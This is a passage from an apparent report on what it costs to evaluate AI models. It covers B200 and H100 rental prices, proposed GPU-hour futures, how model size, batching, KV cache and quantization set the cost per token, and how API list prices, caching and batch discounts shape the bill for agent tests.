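The B200 readings from late 2026 are much further apart. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for November 28. SemiAnalysis' page showed a composite B200 price of $3.68 in mid-November. A third series, in EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026), compares May with November but gives no dollar amounts.

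| B200 series | Latest reading | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ornn, from Tunguz | $4.95, late April | Spot prices from live trading |
| SemiAnalysis composite | $3.68, shown in mid-November | Market prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and resellers, with no contract survey |
| "Implied" price, from EconoTimes | $9.52, November 28 | Not stated, owner not named |
| Series by contract length, from EconoTimes | Percentage changes only, May and November | Spot, one-year and two-year terms, owner not named |

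Different dates may explain part of the difference. The $3.68 appeared beside the label "Apr 2026", which may apply only to the contract prices in that row or may mean that the whole row was out of date. The mix of sellers is a less likely explanation, because SemiAnalysis gives extra weight to hyperscalers, which usually charge more, and this should have made its figure the higher one.

An "implied" price is normally calculated from another price, such as that of a traded contract, instead of being observed directly. EconoTimes does not explain the calculation. Its H100 price of $2.95 is within 5% of SemiAnalysis' $2.82, so the method does not inflate every chip's price. Its H200 price is odder, because it rose 14.7% in one week to $6.88, more than twice the H100 price. A jump that large suggests either a very tight market or an index based on few trades.

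A high B200 price is possible. According to SemiAnalysis, AWS customers in early 2026 were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on spot terms, around the time Ornn's index was near $2.31. One customer could therefore pay about six times as much as another for the same type of chip. Until the publisher of the $9.52 figure explains how it is calculated, a tester budgeting for B200s would do better to ask two or three sellers for quotes.

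### Futures on the price of a GPU-hour

When chip prices can rise by 38% in five months, a buyer may want to fix a price in advance without signing a year's contract. Futures, which are exchange-traded contracts, do this for many commodities. In May 2026, CME Group, which runs the largest derivatives exchanges, and Silicon Data, which publishes GPU price indexes, announced plans for H100 and B200 futures (Markets Media, *CME, Silicon Data Offer First Compute Futures*, 2026). ICE announced rival contracts on Ornn's index a week later.

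CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) set October 5 as the first trading day, subject to review by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator. The CFTC extended its review to November 9, citing "novel or complex issues", according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026). Bautzer (2026) reported in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* that CME's chief executive complained about the long review because the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product. In mid-November, trading had not begun, and CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* still described the futures as awaiting review.

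The October readings illustrate the problem behind most of the regulator's doubts. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) notes that buyers and sellers mostly negotiate prices privately and that prices vary widely by provider, region and contract. It questions whether computing power is standardized enough yet to support futures. An exchange may list only contracts that are hard to manipulate, and a contract that pays out in cash needs a settlement price that reliably reflects the market. The difference between $2.74 and $3.53 would change the payout on one CME contract by $577.

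Each futures contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month, and settles in cash. The buyer receives the difference if the index ends above the agreed price and pays it if the index ends below.

Suppose a tester will need eight H100s for a month next spring. The index, the price from the tester's usual seller, and the futures contract are all at $3.00 per GPU-hour. The tester buys eight contracts, covering 5,840 GPU-hours, to hold the cost at $17,520. The table gives four invented outcomes.

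| What happens | Index | Seller's price | Rental bill | Futures gain or loss | Net cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both prices rise | $3.60 | $3.60 | $21,024 | +$3,504 | $3.00 |
| Both prices fall | $2.40 | $2.40 | $14,016 | −$3,504 | $3.00 |
| The seller's price rises more | $3.60 | $4.20 | $24,528 | +$3,504 | $3.60 |
| Only the index falls | $2.40 | $3.00 | $17,520 | −$3,504 | $3.60 |

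In general,

Net cost per GPU-hour = agreed futures price + (seller's price − index at settlement)

A futures contract removes the risk that the whole market moves, but not the risk that the tester's own seller changes its prices differently, which traders call basis risk. CME's contracts would follow on-demand prices at neoclouds and exclude hyperscalers, so they would suit a customer of Lambda or Runpod better than a customer of Azure. They could also be a poor hedge for someone who needs a one-year contract. A futures contract that followed SemiAnalysis' composite would have paid the buyer nothing between January and March 2026, while one-year prices rose by 32%.

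A hedge that pays out in cash also does not guarantee access to a machine. When on-demand chips sold out that February, a tester with a perfect hedge would have had the money for H100s but been unable to rent them on demand.

CME planned to charge non-members $5.50 to trade a contract and $1.35 to settle it in cash, which together come to less than one cent per GPU-hour, before any broker's charges. The contract's size is a bigger obstacle for small evaluations. The earlier example of an open-weight model on four rented GPUs used 300 GPU-hours, less than half of what one contract covers.

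Testers who buy tokens through an API would need futures on token prices. In October the Hyperliquid Policy Center, an advocacy group, asked the CFTC to allow those as well. Small testers may gain more from other people's trading in GPU futures. If lenders could use these futures to insure against falling rents, neoclouds might offer more machines on short terms.

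## How model size and serving set the cost of a token

A tester who rents chips pays by the hour, but an evaluation uses tokens. The link between them is throughput, the number of tokens that the rented chips process each second:

Cost per million tokens = GPUs × hourly price per GPU × 1,000,000 / (tokens per second × 3,600)

Eight GPUs at $3 each cost $24 an hour. At 2,000 tokens per second they process 7.2 million tokens in that hour, so a million tokens cost $3.33. At 200 tokens per second the same GPUs cost $33.33 per million tokens. Both speeds occur in practice. Model size explains part of such differences, but the number of requests the GPUs handle at once often matters more.

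### Arithmetic and active parameters

A language model processes a token by multiplying the numbers that represent it by the model's parameters and adding up the results. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs about two operations per parameter. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) builds a full cost model on this rule.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each new token to the earlier ones. In a standard design, attention adds about 4 × layers × width × context length operations per token, where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. Llama 3 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192. Its parameters account for 140 billion operations per token, and attention adds as many again once the context reaches about 53,000 tokens.

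Agents often go beyond that length. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed recorded sessions of coding agents on several open-weight models in *AgentX*. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, half of the requests had at least 88,000 input tokens. Developers have responded with kinds of attention that need less compute. Some layers of V4 Pro compress every four earlier tokens into one entry and use only 1,024 of these entries for each new token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

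The largest open-weight models also leave most of their parameters unused for any one token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most parameters are in separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few experts for each token. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token, called its active parameters. It therefore does 64 billion operations per token, not counting attention. This is less than half as many as Llama 3 70B, although Kimi K2.6 is 14 times as large.

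The number of active parameters is a poor guide to ability. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model with 8 or 16 billion active parameters whose base version performs about as well as the base version of V4 Pro, which has 49 billion.

### Memory and total parameters

The router may pick any expert for the next token, so the chips have to hold all of them. Memory therefore depends on the total number of parameters:

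Memory needed = total parameters × bytes per parameter + stored context of all open conversations

A model with a trillion parameters needs 1,000 GB of memory at one byte per parameter. Eight H100s, with 80 GB each, have 640 GB, so the model does not fit. Eight H200s, with 141 GB each, have 1,128 GB, which holds the model but leaves only 128 GB, as calculated for Kimi K2.6 by Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs. Cheap H100s are therefore useful to someone testing this model only if they are part of a networked cluster or run a smaller version of the model.

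The remaining memory holds the stored context, usually called the KV cache. For every token in a conversation, the model computes intermediate results that later tokens need, and the chips keep these to avoid computing them again. Llama 3 70B stores about 0.33 MB per token at two bytes per number, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes 33 GB, and 128 GB would hold only three such conversations.

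Newer designs store far less data for each conversation. In 69 of the 93 layers listed in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the stored data stays the same size however long the conversation gets, so the model's parameters take up most of the memory.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Operations per token, before attention | Size with mostly 4-bit parameters | Smallest eight-chip machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
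| Kimi K2.6 | 1.0 trillion | 32 billion | 64 billion | 500–630 GB | H200 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 98 billion | 865 GB | H200 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 208 billion | 1,560 GB | B300 |

These sizes are more than half a byte (four bits) per parameter because 4-bit versions usually keep some parts of the model at higher precision. For Kimi K2.6, the upper figure would leave 10 GB of memory free on eight H100s, which is too little for serious use.

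A model that fits poorly on its chips can be expensive to serve. Umans, a small hosting company, describes its first week with Kimi K3 in *Kimi K3 from day zero*. The parameters alone slightly exceeded the 1,536 GB of memory on eight B200s, so the company used sixteen. Its first working setup could safely run only two agent sessions at a time, because with four or eight the memory for stored context filled up and work stopped. At the late-April rental price of $4.95 an hour per B200, the sixteen chips would cost about $79 an hour to run those two sessions. Dividing the model differently among the same chips made room for roughly 150 sessions of 150,000 tokens each, though the chips could not have generated replies for all of them at a useful speed.

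Memory beyond what the model takes up is especially valuable because it holds the context of conversations. The B300 has only about 50% more memory than the B200, but Quilici and colleagues found that eight B300s held about 43 million tokens of context for DeepSeek V4 Pro, nearly twice the 22 million on eight B200s. The model takes up 865 GB on both machines, so nearly all the additional memory is available for context.

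### Why writing is slower than reading

When a model reads its input, all the tokens are available at once, so the chips can load a parameter from memory and apply it to thousands of tokens. Arithmetic speed therefore limits how fast the model reads. When the model writes, each token depends on the one before, so the chips have to load the active parameters again for every token, and memory speed becomes the limit.

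Eight H200s can in theory do about 15.8 quadrillion 8-bit operations and load 38.4 TB from memory each second. For a model with 32 billion active parameters at one byte each, reading 100,000 tokens requires 6.4 quadrillion operations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Writing 100,000 tokens requires loading the 32 GB of active parameters once per token, which takes at least 83 seconds in total. Both times leave out attention.

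Real systems generate tokens far more slowly than the memory limit allows. A GPU normally runs a model as thousands of small programs, and starting and synchronizing them takes time. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes software called TileRT that merges them into one continuous program. On eight B200s, TileRT generated 340 tokens per second with GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model. That was three times the best speed of conventional software at the same precision, but less than a quarter of the roughly 1,500 tokens per second that the memory speed would allow.

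### Batching

While the chips write one reply, most of their capacity for arithmetic is idle. They can use it by working on several requests together, so that each parameter they load serves all of them. This is called batching. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token and runs on one chip, Erdil gives the chip time per token as the larger of two quantities:

- loading time: bytes per parameter × parameters / (batch size × memory speed)
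- arithmetic time: 2 × parameters / arithmetic speed

Loading time per token falls as the batch grows, while arithmetic time stays the same. They are equal when

Batch size = bytes per parameter × arithmetic speed / (2 × memory speed)

For an H200 at one byte per parameter, this is about 206 requests. With only four requests, each token takes about 50 times as much chip time as in a full batch.

A mixture-of-experts model gains less from the first few additional requests, because different tokens use different experts. Kimi K2.6 uses 8 of about 385 experts in each layer for each token. If the experts were selected at random, four requests would use about 8% of them at each step and 64 requests about 74%. The chips would load about nine times as many expert parameters for 16 times as many requests.

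SemiAnalysis measures these effects with InferenceX, a public benchmark that runs open-weight models on real chips. Its *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* reports May 2026 results for requests with 8,192 input and 1,024 output tokens. SemiAnalysis calculates costs from what a large cloud company pays to own the chips, $1.41 an hour for an H200 and $1.95 for a B200. The table instead uses late-April rental prices, about $3.15 an hour for an H200 and $4.95 for a B200. The model runs with 4-bit parameters on both chips, but in different formats.

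| Requests at once | H200: output speed per request | H200: tokens/s per GPU | H200: cost per million | B200: output speed per request | B200: tokens/s per GPU | B200: cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91 | 384 | $2.28 | 111 | 947 | $1.45 |
| 8 | 70 | 590 | $1.48 | 91 | 1,537 | $0.89 |
| 16 | 47 | 798 | $1.10 | 67 | 2,319 | $0.59 |
| 32 | 29 | 991 | $0.88 | 47 | 3,203 | $0.43 |
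| 64 | 17 | 1,175 | $0.75 | 32 | 3,879 | $0.35 |

Serving 64 requests at once instead of 4 cuts the cost of a token by 67% on the H200 and 76% on the B200. Serving a single request would probably cost about three times as much per token as serving four, since it would run only a little faster than each of the four does. Serving more requests at once slows each reply, but this is acceptable for most evaluations unless the agent has a time limit.

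These costs are averages over input and output tokens, and about eight in nine tokens are input. At 64 requests, charging the whole H200 bill to output alone would give $6.71 per million output tokens. A throughput figure reported without specifying which tokens are counted can therefore be off by a factor of nine for this workload.

Batching does not help with all the work. *SnowballCost* (2026) divides the cost of writing into the loading of parameters, which requests share, and the loading of stored context, which each request needs for itself. The second part is proportional to

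input length × output length + (output length)² / 2

With 10,000 input tokens, doubling the output from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens multiplies this part by 2.7. In a test that mixed twelve short replies with four of about 65,000 tokens, the formula predicted 459 seconds and the measured time was 473. Long reasoning therefore costs more per token than short answers, even on busy chips.

### Why small evaluations pay for idle chips

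A company that hosts a model for many customers can usually keep its batches large, while a tester has only the attempts in one evaluation to batch. In the worked example of 200 attempts on four rented GPUs, the chips process 410 million tokens in 300 GPU-hours. That is about 380 tokens per second per GPU, almost exactly the H200's throughput with four requests at once. If the tester could keep 32 requests running and throughput rose as it does in the table, the job would take about 115 GPU-hours and cost $345 instead of $900.

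Keeping 32 requests running takes more than 32 simultaneous attempts, because an agent sends no request while its commands run in the sandbox. If attempts spend half their time there, 32 of them keep only about 16 requests running on average. Attempts also finish at different times, and a few long ones may occupy the whole machine at the end. Starting with the tasks that usually take longest helps.

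Setup adds more idle time. Nvidia's instructions for DeepSeek V4 Pro allow 1.5 to 3 hours for the first download of the 865 GB model. On eight H200s at $3.15 an hour each, the wait costs $38 to $76 unless the tester downloads the model to storage before renting the chips.

### Stored context in agent tests

In the earlier example of a 60-step agent, resending the record at each step brings the total input to 1.83 million tokens. If the chips still hold the context from the previous step, they have to process only the new tokens, which add up to 60,000 over the whole run, or 3% of the total.

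The time saved can be large. When Umans sent Kimi K3 a prompt of just over a million tokens, the first word of the reply took 151 seconds to arrive. A follow-up in the same conversation took two seconds.

Costs per token look very low on such work. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* gives $0.009 per million tokens for coding agents, based on what it costs a large cloud company to own the chips. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* gives $0.30 per million for single requests on the B200. Much of the difference arises because the lower figure counts reused tokens as if the chips had processed them afresh. A tester who multiplied 1.83 million tokens by the single-request figure would greatly overestimate the cost of an attempt.

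The saving depends on the next request reaching a chip that still has the context in memory. Quilici and colleagues describe a test of another model, MiniMax M3, in which each chip kept its own separate store. Only 29% of the context that requests needed was in memory, when 96% could have been, because sessions often returned to the wrong chip. Running too many attempts at once can cause a similar problem, because new context displaces old. Beyond some point, adding attempts to fill the batch costs more than it saves.

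### When a dearer chip gives cheaper tokens

In the Kimi K2.6 measurements, the B200 cost 57% more per hour than the H200 but processed 2.5 to 3.3 times as many tokens with the same number of requests, so its tokens were cheaper. When both ran at 32 output tokens per second per request, the B200 processed about four times as many tokens, so it would remain cheaper per token until its hourly price reached about four times the H200's.

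The B200 figures are for four chips, which are enough to hold the model, but some sellers rent only groups of eight. With four requests spread over eight B200s, throughput falls to 532 tokens per second per GPU and the cost rises to $2.58 per million tokens, compared with $2.28 on eight H200s. The B200 therefore loses its cost advantage if the tester has too few requests to keep the chips busy.

The cost of a token also depends on the number format. The B200 can do arithmetic directly on 4-bit numbers, which the H100 and H200 cannot. When SemiAnalysis ran the B200 and H200 with Moonshot's original 4-bit format, which doesn't use this ability, the B200's throughput was only 1.7 times the H200's at 26 tokens per second, barely enough to offset its higher rental price. With short requests of about 1,000 tokens in and out, the H200 was cheaper even at ownership cost, at $1.15 per million tokens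 against $1.36, in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*.

Comparisons with the H100 look much more one-sided. For Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* reports that the B300 does 12 times as much work per dollar as the H100. This compares 4-bit numbers on the B300 with 8-bit numbers on the H100, and SemiAnalysis notes that older chips can remain competitive when there are few requests. Quilici and colleagues found this for DeepSeek V4 Pro, where the H200 matched the B200 per dollar at low loads but fell behind at high loads because it had too little memory.

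Measurements of the same two chips can also differ. Umans found that a B300 generated three times as many tokens as a B200 with Kimi K3, at about 1.4 times the price, which would cut the cost of a token by 53%. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reports only 1.5 times as many on coding-agent work, which would cut the cost by about 8%. Umans cleared the stored context before every round, while agent work reuses most of it, and the two tests also used different software.

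Software can affect throughput more than the chip does. In *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), three software techniques raise the throughput of one B300 from about 1,000 to 14,000 tokens per second. Software can also matter more than the size of the model. On B200s at 50 tokens per second per user, DeepSeek V4 Pro had less than half the throughput that SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200* reports for the smaller Kimi K2.6. At 75 tokens per second per user, V4 Pro's best result came from different software and was 21% higher than Kimi K2.6's. A tester without specialist engineers will probably get lower throughput than these benchmarks report, so a trial of an hour or two on the actual tasks is a better basis for a budget.

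### Quantization and the identity of the model

Quantization stores a model's parameters at lower precision, such as four bits instead of eight or sixteen. The model then takes up less memory, loads faster, and computes faster on chips with circuits for low-precision arithmetic. On the same B300 with Qwen3.5, going from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers raised throughput from 1,847 to 4,547 tokens per second and made tokens 59% cheaper, according to SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · B300 · Precision comparison*.

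Rounding the parameters changes the model a little, but average scores suggest that large models lose little performance. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compares 8-bit and 4-bit versions of one model on eleven benchmarks. The 4-bit version needs 370 GB instead of 646 GB and averages 78.19 instead of 78.95. Some individual scores changed more, with two mathematics benchmarks falling by about 2.5 points and one coding benchmark rising by 1.2.

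The loss also depends on which numbers the developer rounds. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a model with 375 billion parameters lost 0.74 points when both its parameters and its intermediate results were rounded to four bits, but had no measurable loss when only the parameters were. Small models lose more points. Two with 3.7 billion and 0.9 billion parameters lost 6.9 and 5.3 points, respectively, in a 4-bit format.

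Some models are released with 4-bit parameters, so testing them at four bits tests the developer's original version. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 this way and trained Kimi K3 for 4-bit parameters from the fine-tuning stage onward, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. But the cheap B200 results for Kimi K2.6 come from a version that somebody converted to a different 4-bit format, so a tester who wants those prices is again testing a modified copy.

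Researchers with limited hardware sometimes have to use low-precision copies of a model. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in language models, used 4-bit copies of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 to fit in the available GPU memory. This seems reasonable for studying how such models work, but it is riskier when the result will support a claim about what a particular model cannot do.

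Most published comparisons use short questions, but small losses could add up over a long task. If an agent has to get 60 steps right in a row, and quantization lowers its success rate at each step from 99.5% to 99%, its chance of finishing falls from 74% to 55%. The true effect is probably smaller because real agents can often notice and correct a mistake, but a benchmark of single answers would hardly show it. Benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding also cannot show whether quantization changes a model's tendency to refuse or deceive.

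A tester can check whether quantization changes the scores by running a sample of the tasks at the developer's original precision. This requires larger chips or more of them, but only for a few hours. If the scores differ, the quantized score may understate what the released model can do, which is worse than overstating it when the ability is dangerous.

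## What evaluators pay when they buy tokens through an API

Most frontier models are closed, meaning outsiders can use them only through the developer's API, at a list price per token. The table gives standard prices per million tokens from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* and, for one open-weight model, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. The DeepSeek prices are from September 2026 and the others from late November. Cached input is text that the seller's chips still hold from an earlier request.

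| Model | Developer | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, from December 1 | Google | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
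| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | $3.00 | $0.15 | $15.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | DeepSeek | $0.66 | $0.022 | $1.98 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak | DeepSeek | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 |

### Why the price does not reveal the size

Closed developers do not publish parameter counts, but price may be a rough guide to relative size within one model family. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and V4 Flash uses 13 billion, according to Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*. V4 Pro therefore uses 3.8 times as many parameters per token, and in September DeepSeek charged three times as much for it.

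The price of a single model can change a lot. karozieminski's *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* dates a permanent 75% price cut for V4 Pro to May 22, 2026. After the cut, DeepSeek charged $0.435 per million input tokens, which implies an earlier price of about $1.74. By September the price had risen to $0.66, or $1.32 at peak hours.

OpenAI charges $4 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra when the work can wait, $8 at the standard rate, $16 in fast mode and $24 in "ultrafast" mode, which will rise to $48 in March 2027. Google's price for Gemini 4 Argon doubled on December 1 because a promotion ended. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, costs five times as much per token when a prompt is longer than 100,000 tokens. A list price covers the physical cost of serving the model and whatever margin the developer can or wants to charge, and outsiders cannot separate the two.

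### From the list price to the bill

The list price is also a poor guide to what a test will cost. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) ran 14 models on the same 47 simulated cases, in which an agent helps a patient to get medical care. The average cost per case ranged from $0.20 to $5.46, so running all 47 cases once cost between $9 and $257 per model. Claude Opus 5 cost 79% more per case than GPT-5.6 Sol, although its list price was only 25% higher and it took 9% fewer steps. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists Opus 5 at $5 for input and $25 for output, and the August version of OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists Sol at $4 and $20.

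Hidden reasoning, which developers charge for as output, is one likely cause. Google, for example, states that its output prices include "thinking tokens". If a model reasons for 3,000 tokens and gives a 200-token answer, the output costs $0.064 at $20 per million tokens, 16 times as much as the answer alone. The tester can look up the number of reasoning tokens after each request but cannot estimate it from the length of the answer.

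Models also differ in how they split text into tokens. Anthropic's newer tokenizer, the program that does the splitting, produces about 30% more tokens from the same text than its predecessor. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, costs $3 per million input tokens, and Sonnet 5.5 costs $2. The price per token is 33% lower, but the price of reading a given document is only about 13% lower because the document is split into more tokens. Tokenizers also differ between companies, so a tester comparing prices should count the tokens in a sample of the actual tasks with each model's own tokenizer.

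Some smaller charges are easy to miss:

- Tool descriptions count as input. Anthropic's tools for using a web browser add about 6,600 tokens to every request, or 396,000 tokens over 60 steps. Without caching, that costs $1.58 with Opus 5.5.
- Anthropic and OpenAI charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, and Google charges $14 after a free allowance.
- All three charge 10% more to keep processing in a chosen region, which a government tester may require.
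- Google does not charge for most failed requests, but since November 13 it has charged for replies longer than 32,000 tokens even if the connection times out.

Tests of hacking ability can cost more per token. Google's autumn promotion on Gemini 4 Argon excluded the "Cyber Permissive" version. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers through a trusted-access programme, costs $20 for input and $100 for output, twice the price of GPT-6 Astra.

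### One attempt, with and without caching

For agents, caching affects the bill more than any of these charges. In the earlier example, an agent's record grows by 1,000 tokens at each of 60 steps. If the model writes 400 of each 1,000 tokens and the rest are instructions and command results, it reads 1.83 million tokens and writes 24,000 over the attempt.

Without caching, Opus 5.5 costs $7.32 for input and $0.48 for output, so input makes up 94% of the bill. Output is five times as expensive per token, but the agent reads 76 tokens for every one it writes.

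With caching, the tester pays to store each new piece of text once and then pays a much lower price each time the model reads it again. For n steps that each add k tokens, of which the model writes w,

Cost = k × n × storing price + k × n(n − 1)/2 × cached price + w × n × output price

Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes, which is $5 per million tokens for Opus 5.5. Storing the 60,000 new tokens costs $0.30, reading 1.77 million cached tokens costs $0.35, and the output still costs $0.48. The total is $1.13, 85% less than without caching.

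| Model | Without caching | With caching | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $15.60 | $1.91 | 88% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $15.60 | $2.27 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $7.80 | $1.13 | 85% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $7.80 | $1.07 | 86% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $3.90 | $0.57 | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | $1.26 | $0.13 | 90% |

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same input and output prices, but with caching the Astra attempt costs 18% more because OpenAI charges twice as much for cached input. (Google has no storing charge for Argon, so the table uses its normal input price for new text. It will start charging to store text for Neon in January 2027.)

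Even with caching, the cost of input still grows with the square of the number of steps. In the Opus 5.5 example, cached reading costs less than output at 60 steps but more beyond about 81. At 200 steps the attempt costs $6.58, 60% of it for cached reading. Without caching, it would cost $82.

These savings depend on how soon each request follows the last. If every command in the sandbox takes longer than five minutes, the stored text expires before each new request and the tester pays to store the whole record again. The Opus 5.5 attempt then costs $9.63, more than it would without caching. Storing the text for an hour costs twice the input price but brings the total down to $1.31, so it is better for tasks with slow commands.

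The scaffold can also make caching less effective. A cache normally works only up to the first change in the text, so an edit near the beginning leaves everything after it uncached. In *BABA-Bench*, the scaffold rewrites a case file in the model's opening instructions after every action. This probably left little text to reuse and may help explain why some models cost several dollars per case.

### Batches, speed and rate limits

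Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all halve their prices for batches, in which the tester submits many requests together and waits for the results. Batches suit tests made of separate questions and grading by a second model, but not agents, because each of an agent's requests depends on the reply to the one before. OpenAI also takes 30% off if it can take up to two hours to complete each request, and 40% off if it can take up to eight. In the worst case, a 60-step attempt by an agent would last five days with the two-hour limit and 20 days with the eight-hour limit.

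For agents, caching usually saves more than the half-price batch discount. The batch discount alone would cut the cost of the Opus 5.5 attempt to $3.90, more than three times its cost with caching. Anthropic lets customers combine the two discounts, but text cached for five minutes will often expire while a batch waits to run.

Faster service costs extra. Anthropic charges double for output up to 2.5 times as fast, and Google charges 1.8 times the standard price for priority service. Few evaluators need this, except perhaps for timed tests.

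Sellers also limit how much a customer can use at once, which affects how long an evaluation takes more than what it costs. DeepSeek allows 500 simultaneous requests to V4 Pro. METR's 1,000 or so attempts could just about all run at the same time under that limit if agents spent half their time waiting for commands to finish. Anthropic has three standard levels of limits and asks customers who need more to contact its sales team, which also negotiates volume discounts.

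### Subscriptions

A monthly subscription can be far cheaper than paying by the token. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents predict world events as they read three months of news, one day at a time. One attempt by GPT-5.5 took 3,700 turns and 12.4 million tokens. The researchers ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the developers' coding plans, at roughly $220 a month each, because the API was expensive. They estimated that the same work would cost "potentially on the order of 10×" more through the API.

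Goel and colleagues do not show how they calculated that figure, but a rough estimate makes it plausible. If the model read an average of 100,000 tokens per turn, almost all of them cached, it would have read 370 million tokens in one attempt. Anthropic's rate card from about June 2026 lists Opus 4.8 at $0.50 per million cached tokens read and $6.25 per million new tokens stored. At those prices, one attempt would cost about $185 for reading cached text and $78 for storing new text. The total, about $263, is more than a month's subscription. They made three attempts per model and also tested a second scaffold.

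For comparison, the evaluators paid about $50 per attempt for DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $150 for Qwen3.6 Plus, both at token prices. A reader comparing spending across the models could easily conclude that GPT-5.5 was cheap to test.

Subscription plans cap usage over a period, so a large evaluation may have to pause until the cap resets. Subscribers also usually access a model through its developer's own coding agent, which makes it harder to run every model in the same scaffold. *FutureSim* built its second scaffold on top of the developers' own agents. A subscription therefore works best for a small team that wants to test a product as customers use it.

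### Choosing a host for an open-weight model

Companies that host the same open-weight model may charge very different prices for it. In September, DeepSeek charged $0.22 per million input tokens and $0.66 per million output tokens for V4 Flash on its own API, and double that at peak hours. Doubleword lists the model at three prices, depending on how long the customer can wait.

| Seller and terms | Input | Cached input | Output |
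|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, peak | $0.44 | $0.014 | $1.32 |
| DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.22 | $0.007 | $0.66 |
| Doubleword, real-time | $0.09 | $0.02 | $0.18 |
| Doubleword, delayed | $0.07 | $0.01 | $0.14 |
| Doubleword, within 24 hours | $0.05 | $0.01 | $0.09 |

The highest output price is almost 15 times the lowest, but the cheaper host may not save any money when running an agent. With caching, the 60-step attempt costs about 4.1 cents at DeepSeek's off-peak prices and 4.5 cents at Doubleword's real-time prices, because Doubleword charges more for cached input. DeepSeek's peak prices apply for only 35 hours a week, all on weekdays, so a tester can usually avoid them. Doubleword warns that its real-time service has limited availability, and its cheapest terms are of little use for agents.

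METR requires a host to provide stable, correct service and not to retain METR's private tasks. These requirements can rule out the cheapest host, and they also rule out some free access. For example, Google offers some Gemini models free of charge, but it uses content from the free service, though not from the paid one, to improve its products.

For *Beyond Success Rate*, a comparison of security agents, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) bought access to open-weight models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. They chose one main host and two reserves for each model. Sending most requests to the same host lets later requests reuse cached text, since one host cannot read another's cache, but the share of requests that missed the cache still varied between runs. They calculated costs from the average price of the three hosts, so their published figures for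 these models are estimates of a typical bill.

Having several hosts also makes a test easier to repeat. According to Yotta Labs (2026), which still sold V4 Flash, DeepSeek had retired the model from its own API by October. When a developer retires a closed model, outside testers normally lose access to it.

### Did dearer chips make tokens dearer?

Rents for H100s on one-year contracts rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, and CoreWeave's on-demand prices rose by 31% late in the year. If developers passed such increases on to customers, token prices should have risen. The table shows how some token prices changed. The first row comes from the September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Pricing*, and the September price for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

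| Date | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | $15.00 | $75.00 |
| About June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| After May 22, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.435 | $0.87 |
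| September 2026, off-peak | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.66 | $1.98 |
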